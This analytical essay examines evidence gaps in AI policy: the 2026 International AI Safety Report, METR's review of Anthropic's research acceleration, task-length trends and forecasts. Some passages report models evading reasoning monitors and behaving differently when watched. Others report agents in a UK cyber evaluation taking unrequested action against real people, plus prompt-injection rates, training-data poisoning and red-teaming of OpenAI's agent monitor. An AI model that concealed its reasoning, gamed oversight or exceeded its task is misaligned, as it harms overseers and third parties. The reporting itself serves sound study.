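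One of these properties is that models usually write out their reasoning on hard problems, where a person or another AI system can read it. Models now depend less on written reasoning. The Chinese news story *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes. The institute also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

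Recent models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows, but the institute tested this only by explicitly telling them to do it. It gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use. The institute still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### What developers know and outsiders do not

Even with better tests, outsiders would lack facts that developers already have. A developer knows what data it used, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. The data matter because researchers have shown that filtering them can stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. An auditor who does not know what a company filtered out has to judge the finished model from its behaviour.

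Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that this cost is growing about 3.5-fold a year, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. A scientist would normally find out what caused a behaviour by training the model twice with one thing changed, but few organisations can afford to do that. Recent open models have helped a little by letting more researchers study how capable systems behave.

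The most serious gap concerns models that a company uses only internally, which can be more capable than anything it sells. Outsiders have sometimes had to infer their effects from a single number. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculated from this figure that AI coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at the company. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

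### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR soon got a much closer look. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

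On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that, in the view of most of the team, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at around double the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
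|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team) |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The analysis with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The index combines many benchmarks into one score. Its confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the wider range in the third row better reflects how much is unknown. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

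METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, with good reason, since developers in the 2025 trial felt faster while working more slowly.

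People who saw only released models could easily have missed the faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. The internal models' scores make that account hard to maintain. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which used evidence from before December 2025, could mention AI speeding up AI research only as one way progress might accelerate by 2030. METR estimates that the faster growth began around October 2025.

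Readers cannot check much of the case for the estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

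Anthropic also controlled some of what METR could examine. The company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

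METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks after that date. If the pace of progress had doubled, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as more than seven months at the old pace.

### Studies that are illegal or dangerous

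Some experiments are hard to run even for people with money and access. In Britain and the United States it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so outside researchers need special authorisation to check whether an image generator will produce it. Companies also watch for signs of malicious use and close the accounts responsible, and a researcher testing a model's safeguards may look much like an attacker. Bengio and colleagues note that these measures can hinder useful safety research.

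Testing for a dangerous capability can also mean asking a model to do something dangerous, such as a task involved in developing weapons. Experiments in biology are particularly restricted for this reason. Publishing the results adds another risk, because a full account of how a model helped with such a task might help someone else attempt it. Researchers may therefore share the details only with the developer and a government, and publish a summary that nobody else can verify.

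In 2026, during an evaluation of cyber capabilities, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), could resume most of its evaluation work around the start of October. By then it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. The changes were necessary, but a more restricted test is less like the real world, so its results may be a poorer guide to what would happen there.

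### What research, disclosure and time can each supply

More research would help with some of these gaps, but others exist only because a company has not published what it knows or because the relevant events have not happened yet.

| What is missing | What would mainly supply it |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that predict behaviour in real use | Research |
| Reliable tests for models that can recognise a test | Research |
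| The contents of training data | Disclosure |
| The performance and use of internal models | Disclosure |
| Slow effects, such as changes in employment | Time |
| The frequency of rare, severe failures | Time, and often disclosure |

Showing that a failure is rare takes many uses of a system. If failures occur at random, observers need to see about 3*N* uses without one to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in *N*. For a rate of one in 10 million, that means about 30 million uses without a failure. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the time of the 2026 edition, so the developer of a popular model could record 30 million uses very quickly. Outside researchers might never see those records unless the developer disclosed them.

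The calculation is less useful for a catastrophe that requires a rare combination of circumstances, because most ordinary conversations provide little evidence about it. Developers also replace their models often, and an old model's safe record is weak evidence about a more capable successor.

So waiting for better evidence makes sense only for some gaps. A few more years would show much more about employment, but waiting alone won't reveal what a company already has on file. The evidence that Anthropic redacted existed in October 2026, and METR had read it. Even where more research would help, someone has to pay for it and give researchers access. A government that postpones a decision until the evidence improves should say who will produce that evidence and how.

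### What disclosure has produced so far

Several jurisdictions have begun to require more openness. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers model documentation and, for the most advanced models, risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, and South Korea has passed requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report said it was too early to assess in detail how such rules would affect companies' practices or the risks.

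That is still largely true of public information about incidents. Incident reports under the European and Californian rules go to public authorities, and SB 53 does not require California's first annual summary of incidents until January 2027. That summary will combine reports and remove names, so it may show how often companies report incidents without letting anyone study a particular case.

Some of the most detailed evidence of 2026 came from voluntary arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents,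 and found some. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, though METR has not verified this.

Outside review has also improved the documents that companies publish. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was so small. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but it based this on evidence that emerged after the release of the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. Without METR's review, readers might not have known how little evidence in the report supported its reassuring conclusion.

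Companies have a legitimate case for withholding some information. Anthropic argues that some of what it knows could help malicious actors, and that other material, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. This concern is not only commercial, because if the danger is that AI research is accelerating too quickly, publishing the methods behind the acceleration would make it worse. METR (2025) accepted similar reasoning when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the redactions justified on balance. In November 2026, it recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them.

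The company decides what to withhold, and it may have motives other than protecting technical secrets. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was working. Protecting secrets also can't explain the wording of the August risk report, since writing "roughly two" instead of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have told a competitor nothing useful.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting METR's assessment at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Lawmakers could then check the evidence without publishing it, although everyone else would still have to rely on their account of it. SB 53 leaves room for a similar check. It lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but requires them to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow,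 and to keep the unredacted information for five years.

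## The trends the report follows and the forecasts it builds on them

Because evidence of harm comes late, the International AI Safety Report relies heavily on quantities that people can measure sooner, such as the computing power developers use, models' test scores, and the number of people who use AI. It uses forecasts and scenarios for what nobody can measure yet.

### What the report counts

Many of the numbers in the 2026 edition come from outside groups, especially METR and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. Searches up to early December 2026 found newer values for only two of the quantities in the table below. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated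 it* (Todd, 2026) reports a score of 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Quantity | Value in the 2026 edition | Who measures it | How often | Newest value by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the largest models | Up about 5 times a year | Epoch AI | As new models appear | None found |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Up 2 to 6 times a year | Researchers, in a 2024 study | Once | None found |
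| Size of training datasets | Up about 2.5 times a year | Outside researchers | No fixed schedule | None found |
| Cost of training a leading model | Up about 3.5 times a year | Outside researchers | No fixed schedule | None found |
| Task length at 50% success | 2 to 2.5 hours | METR | After some major releases | About a working week |
| Task length at 80% success | 20 to 30 minutes | METR | After some major releases | None found |
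| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | Over 80% | Developers and Epoch AI | As new models appear | None found |
| FrontierMath | About 25% | Epoch AI | As new models appear | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming problems) | A chart of scores up to November 2025 | Epoch AI | As new models appear | None found |
| Weekly users of leading AI systems | At least 700 million | AI companies | When companies announce them | None found |
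| US workers who use AI | Up from 30% to 46% | Survey researchers | No fixed schedule | None found |
| Companies with safety frameworks | 12 | The report's own writers | Each edition or update | None found |

Training compute, the computing power used to build a model, has grown about fivefold a year. Bengio and colleagues write in one passage that the largest models could use 125 times as much compute by 2030 as today's, and in another that they could use about 3,000 times as much. The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different numbers of years, because fivefold annual growth gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five. In a third passage, they project 10,000-fold growth from GPT-4 in 2023 to 2030, or about 3.7-fold a year.

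Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. If a new model performs as well as an older one after using a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. The 2024 study estimated that efficiency improves about threefold a year, with an uncertainty range of twofold to sixfold. Over five years, twofold annual growth multiplies efficiency by 32 and sixfold annual growth by nearly 7,800. Bengio and colleagues write that progress at the top of the range would let developers match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That is too cautious, since sixfold annual growth would exceed a hundredfold improvement in under three years.

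Multiplying the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency gives a rough measure of how fast the total input to training is rising, which is by a factor of 10 to 30 a year. All of that range comes from uncertainty about efficiency. A government that tracked only the size of training runs would therefore miss the gains in efficiency, which are harder to measure than compute.

A shortage of data or money could slow the growth. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text (a token is a word or part of one), and the largest training sets are already nearly that large. Developers can add images and video, or have models write new training material, though model-written material works best in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Each training run in the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Bengio and colleagues think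 energy and chip constraints probably won't stop the growth before 2030, but they are unsure whether investors will keep paying for it.

Increasing the inputs to a model does not guarantee a more useful product. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as expected for its size. Inputs are most useful as an early sign that new capabilities may be coming, and tests are needed to find out what those capabilities are.

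Two of the tests in the table can measure little further improvement. Leading models already outperform PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond, and the score on FrontierMath has reached 94%. Epoch AI therefore also combines many tests into one index, which can still track progress after models approach the top score on individual tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the software tests alone, however, Fable leads by 167 to 164. The index is useful for comparing models over time, but a policymaker can't tell what two extra points would let somebody do.

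The adoption figures show how many people AI could affect, but they depend heavily on who collects them. The same edition reports that 46% of American workers use AI and that reported use in the US ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The first figure probably counts people who use AI at all, while the sector figures count businesses that say they use it. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10% in many poorer countries, but these estimates come largely from Microsoft's data on Windows users, which the company adjusts to account for phone use and people without a computer.

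### Counting safeguards

The Second Key Update reported that at least 12 companies had a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document describing the tests a developer will run and the protections it will add as its models become more capable. The number had more than doubled in 2025. The 2026 edition instead counts the companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and also arrives at 12. A company that left an old framework unchanged would belong in the first count but not the second, so readers can't safely treat the two as the same series. Neither count measures how strict the frameworks are or whether the companies follow them.

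The success rate of prompt injection attacks is a better measure of actual protection. It had fallen slightly, but skilled attackers still got past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt independently had a 6.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 50% of the time with ten attempts and 97% of the time with 50. To bring the ten-attempt rate down to 5%, a developer would have to stop about 99.5% of individual attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures, but the example shows why a model that blocks most attacks can still be easy to misuse.

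Attackers can also interfere with training. Researchers found that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to make it misbehave in response to particular prompts, regardless of the model's size. Another study invited the public to attack AI models and collected more than 60,000 successful prompt injections. Bengio and his co-writers concluded from such evidence that getting round safeguards may be becoming easier relative to building them.

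Developers have responded by combining several safeguards, a strategy called defence-in-depth. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that check its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use the product. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if the attacks that beat one safeguard also tend to beat the others, the combined failure rate could be close to 10%. Developers need to test the whole system, because testing each safeguard separately doesn't show whether they miss the same attacks.

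As a safeguard, developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training a model. This seems to prevent complex behaviour, such as helping with weapons, better than simple behaviour, such as using offensive language. After release, watermarks can help people trace AI-generated content, but companies apply them inconsistently and users can often remove them.

The Second Key Update also estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had narrowed. This is one of the more useful numbers in the series because governments can use it to estimate how long they have to prepare. If the best closed model acquires a dangerous ability, a model that anyone can download will probably have it within about a year.

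### How METR measures task length

The task-length measure describes an AI agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents often know enough to do each step of a job but struggle to carry out many steps in sequence, so the length of a task is a reasonable guide to its difficulty.

For the original version, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, that took people anywhere from seconds to many hours. It then paid skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to do them, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid extra for speed or success, and people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong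 answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). This gives a single very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates.

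The AI agent then tries every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve gives the chance that the agent will succeed at a task, depending on how long the task takes a person. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% reading. The 80% reading is the shorter human time at which the curve passes through 80%.

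The 2026 edition gives the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time as about 2.5 hours in one passage and just over two hours in another. For 80% success, the length is 20 to 30 minutes, about one-sixth as long. Bengio and colleagues also write that models with a 50% success rate at 2.5 hours succeed less than 25% of the time at four hours. But a curve that passes through 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 2.5 hours would still be at about 41% at four hours. Either the curve overestimates success on long tasks, or the figures come from different sets of results.

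A reading of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a reading of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

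The trend comes from repeating the measurement for successive models. The 50% reading was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. That is a 1,500-fold increase in about six years, so the reading doubled roughly every seven months.

### Why the tasks may flatter the systems

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can score the results. Most jobs are messier because they involve missing information, other people, and results that are hard to judge. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

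The human times may also be too long. METR's testers start each task without background knowledge, much like new employees, and someone who already knew the project might finish in a fraction of the time. An agent measured at two hours may therefore replace less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

At least one bias instead lowers the models' measured time horizons. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, so it underestimates how long hard tasks take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between human testers could have a larger effect, moving the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error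 that affects all models equally doesn't change the rate of growth. Governments should therefore trust METR's estimate of how fast task length is growing more than any particular figure in hours.

Even if a doubling time is reliable, some doublings may be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth came from models moving through this easier range, which might have been a reason to expect slower growth afterwards.

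The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

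By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Longer tasks are hard to produce, and money is only part of the problem. In a reply included in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a METR employee described a set of long tasks that METR developed with Epoch AI. Models had apparently mastered some of the tasks before the set was finished.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on 20 November, which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are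 consistent with Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, which found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

Companies' own data suggest a much larger gap between tests and ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a projection of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The projection had the best models completing tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% success on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's own estimate was about 12 minutes and Google's about nine, so the projection was 133 times the first and 177 times the second.

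The comparison is not quite fair to METR, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index rather than from a METR measurement. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, the difference is very large for these objections to explain, and the companies' figures are probably the better guide to effects on jobs because they are closer to the work that employers would want AI to do. METR's tasks may be more informative about what AI can do for someone who can choose a well-defined goal and check the result automatically, as a programmer looking for a software flaw often can.

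### From 30 minutes to a working week

Bengio and colleagues extend the trend from 30-minute tasks, which AI completes with 80% success, by doubling the task length every seven months. They correctly calculate that at this rate AI would complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The table starts from 30 minutes at the end of 2025 and also shows the results if the length doubled every 3.6 months, the rate that Faisal reports from METR's November update.

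| End of year | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.6 hours | 5 hours |
| 2027 | 5.4 hours | 51 hours |
| 2028 | 18 hours | 510 hours |
| 2030 | 190 hours | 52,000 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 190 hours is nearly five weeks of work and 52,000 hours is about 26 years. Nobody should take the second figure literally, because METR has no tasks nearly that long and no person could be timed on one. But the two columns differ by a factor of more than 270 after five years, which shows how unreliable a long extrapolation is when the growth rate can change.

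The 50% reading is the better one to compare with late 2026, since the reported working week is presumably at 50% success, METR's usual headline figure. If 2.5 hours at the end of 2025 had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about eight hours a year later, roughly a fifth of the reported working week.

Slightly less than half of this gap existed before the 2026 edition came out. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, after the edition's deadline for evidence, at nearly five hours, and later revised the figure to 5.3. Extending the seven-month trend from there gives about 17 hours by the end of 2026. Faster growth, perhaps along with the change of tasks, accounts for the difference between 17 hours and 40.

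People who followed the measurements closely were also surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes the forecast she made in January 2026. Her middle estimate for the 50% reading at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. Within two months METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. By November the reported reading was about 40 hours.

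### Four scenarios for 2030

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues supplement the extrapolation with four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, all of which they treat as plausible. The OECD based the scenarios on published evidence and expert opinion.

In the first scenario, progress stalls soon after 2025 because larger training runs bring diminishing returns or investors lose interest. AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but it still makes things up and needs detailed instructions and checking. The OECD compares this pattern of progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

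In the second scenario, progress slows. AI becomes a useful assistant that can use a computer, remember relevant facts and correct some of its own mistakes, but it does not learn new skills well. The comparison is with antibiotics, where researchers made many discoveries between the 1940s and 1960s and then found new ones much harder to find.

If progress continues at its recent pace, AI in 2030 is more like an expert colleague. It can do many computer-based professional tasks that would take a person a month, while people set the general direction. Developers overcome some of today's weaknesses in memory and learning, much as chip-makers kept doubling computing power for five decades.

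In the last scenario, progress accelerates, partly because AI contributes more and more to AI research. By 2030, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive work and can pursue broad goals on their own, revising them when circumstances change. They remain worse than people at most physical tasks. The OECD's example of accelerating progress is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

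The first scenario already looks unlikely for programming, since progress did not stall after 2025. The third may arrive early by the same measure. A month of work is about four times as long as a week, so task length would have to double only twice more, which would take about seven months at the recent rate and 14 at the older one. But the third scenario also involves dealing with other people, learning on the job and doing some physical work, which METR's chart does not cover. The weak results on judgement tasks and inside companies fit the second scenario better. Different parts of AI may follow different scenarios.

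The OECD attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, and Bengio and colleagues report little agreement among experts about which is most likely. This makes the scenarios useful for testing whether a government's policy would still work in each of them. But they cannot serve as a warning as a forecast can, because no outcome between stagnation and superhuman performance would prove them wrong.

### What the forecasters expected

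The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for numerical forecasts that could be checked later. In their median scenario, AI uses 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also expected autonomous vehicles to remain limited in 2030 because of public resistance, regulation and the cost of infrastructure. It is too early to score either forecast.

In a separate pilot study, forecasters estimated how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, or three times the earlier rate. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events of many kinds, gave 8%. METR's November estimate of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic makes 8% look low, although it falls short of a tripling and covers only one company and a different base period.

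FrontierMath allows a firmer conclusion because its problems are unpublished, to keep them out of training data, and more than 60 mathematicians have vetted them. About a quarter of the problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the hardest quarter can take leading mathematicians hours or days. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, the best models solved under 2%.

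In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts gave even odds that AI would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd reports that models reached 94% by September 2026. If the forecasts and Todd's figure refer to the same problems, AI passed 55% more than a year before the end of 2027 and 75% more than four years before the end of 2030.

The two figures may not cover the same problems. Bengio and colleagues say the forecast is about "undergraduate-level" FrontierMath problems, while Todd's figure is for FrontierMath without that qualifier. On any likely reading, the experts underestimated the pace of progress, although the exact size of their error is uncertain. Suppose the forecast covered only the easiest quarter of the problems and Todd's 94% covers the whole set. The models then failed six of every 100 problems. Even if all six were among the 25 easiest, the models solved 19 of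 those 25, or 76%, which is still just above the level expected for 2030. Most of the failures were probably among the harder problems. If Todd's figure instead covers only the easier problems, the two figures are directly comparable.

One miss of this kind does not make somebody a bad forecaster. If a forecast gives even odds that AI will reach a milestone by a certain date, AI should reach it sooner about half the time. Judging forecasters fairly takes many forecasts, which Todd's scorecard provides. He looked back over 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public most, and AI experts less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he considers his own forecasts better than most.

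The ten misses in his results are weaker evidence of a general bias than they appear, because a single unexpected speedup in AI progress could have made many forecasts wrong at once. The results also cover only eighteen months, and forecasters who overcorrect now could be too optimistic about the next period.

### Using forecasts as warnings

A warning has to come early enough for somebody to act on it. Suppose a government needed two years to prepare for AI that could solve 75% of these problems, and planned around the even-odds date of 2030. It would have started work at the end of 2028, more than two years after models had reached that level. If preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early, the government should plan around the earliest date that forecasters consider reasonably possible, such as the date by which they see a 10% chance. It would then often prepare too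 early, so this approach makes most sense for measures that are cheap or easy to reverse.

Officials should worry most about bias in a forecast when the estimate is close to the probability at which their decision would change. In the worked example of the evidence dilemma, acting early was worthwhile if the chance of harm was above about 14%. A forecaster who says 10% when the evidence supports 20% would lead the government to wait when it should act. If the evidence supports 2% or 60%, halving the figure would not change the decision.

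Forecasts are more useful when combined with measurements. A government can use a forecast to decide when to begin preparing, and add an if-then commitment to act sooner if a model passes a certain test. This limits the damage if the forecast underestimates how fast AI will advance. Cotra could see within two months that her numbers were too low because METR had published a new measurement, but the forecasts in an annual report stay in print for a year unless somebody corrects them.

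A forecast of how well models will solve FrontierMath's mathematics problems does not predict how much harm they will cause. The experts could have been right about every score and still been wrong about how criminals, employers or governments would use the models.

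## How the report separates leading signals from observed harms

Governments can use benchmark scores to learn what an AI model may be able to do, and police reports to learn what people have already done with one. The International AI Safety Report uses both kinds of evidence and distinguishes them in general terms, but it does not sort its measurements by how close they are to actual harm.

### The report's own distinctions

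In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that some emerging risks are "already materialising, with documented harms", while others are more uncertain but could be severe. They add in the introduction that there is now "robust empirical evidence" for harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For other risks, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

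There is robust evidence that AI-generated media causes harm, but data on the harm's frequency and severity are scarce. Bengio and colleagues also warn that including a risk in their chapter does not mean it is likely or severe, so readers have to look at the evidence for each one.

In economics, leading indicators such as new building permits tend to change before the wider economy does, while lagging indicators such as the average length of unemployment change afterwards. The executive summary and introduction of the 2026 edition don't sort evidence into "leading" and "lagging" indicators, and neither does the Chair's late note in the 2025 edition. The distinction is a reader's interpretation, but it fits the report's reasoning. In the 2025 note, Bengio treated the test scores of OpenAI's o3 much like a leading indicator. He wrote that earlier advances in science and programming skills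 had produced more evidence of cyber and biological risks, and that the scores also mattered for jobs and loss of control. But he added that there was no evidence yet about o3's effects in the real world.

### A ladder from inputs to attributed harm

One way to arrange the evidence is in six levels, from the resources that go into AI to the damage AI has caused. The section on cyberattacks has its own table of threats, but these levels can cover every risk in the report.

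| Rung | Definition | Example | What it takes to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Resources that developers use to build AI | Computing power for training, up about fivefold a year | A model that does better on a relevant test |
| Capability in tests | A score on a fixed set of tasks | o3's results in programming and science | An experiment in which the ability produces a worrying effect |
| Behaviour in laboratory settings | What models do, or what people do with them, under controlled conditions | Listeners taking a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases | A real case outside the laboratory |
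| Documented use | A confirmed case of somebody using AI in a way that could do damage | Criminals cloning a voice to impersonate an executive | A victim or a measurable loss |
| Recorded harm | Damage that has happened and that somebody has recorded | A company transferring millions to fraudsters | A comparison with what would have happened without AI |
| Harm attributed to AI | The part of the damage that AI caused | A 5.2% fall in writers' earnings on one freelance platform after ChatGPT's release | |

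The last step is usually the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. According to OpenAI's data, around 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues calculate is about 490,000 people. But in any group of 700 million people, some would have such a crisis in an ordinary week even without chatbots. People who are already vulnerable also tend to use AI more heavily, so simply comparing heavy and light users would exaggerate the chatbot's effect. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem.

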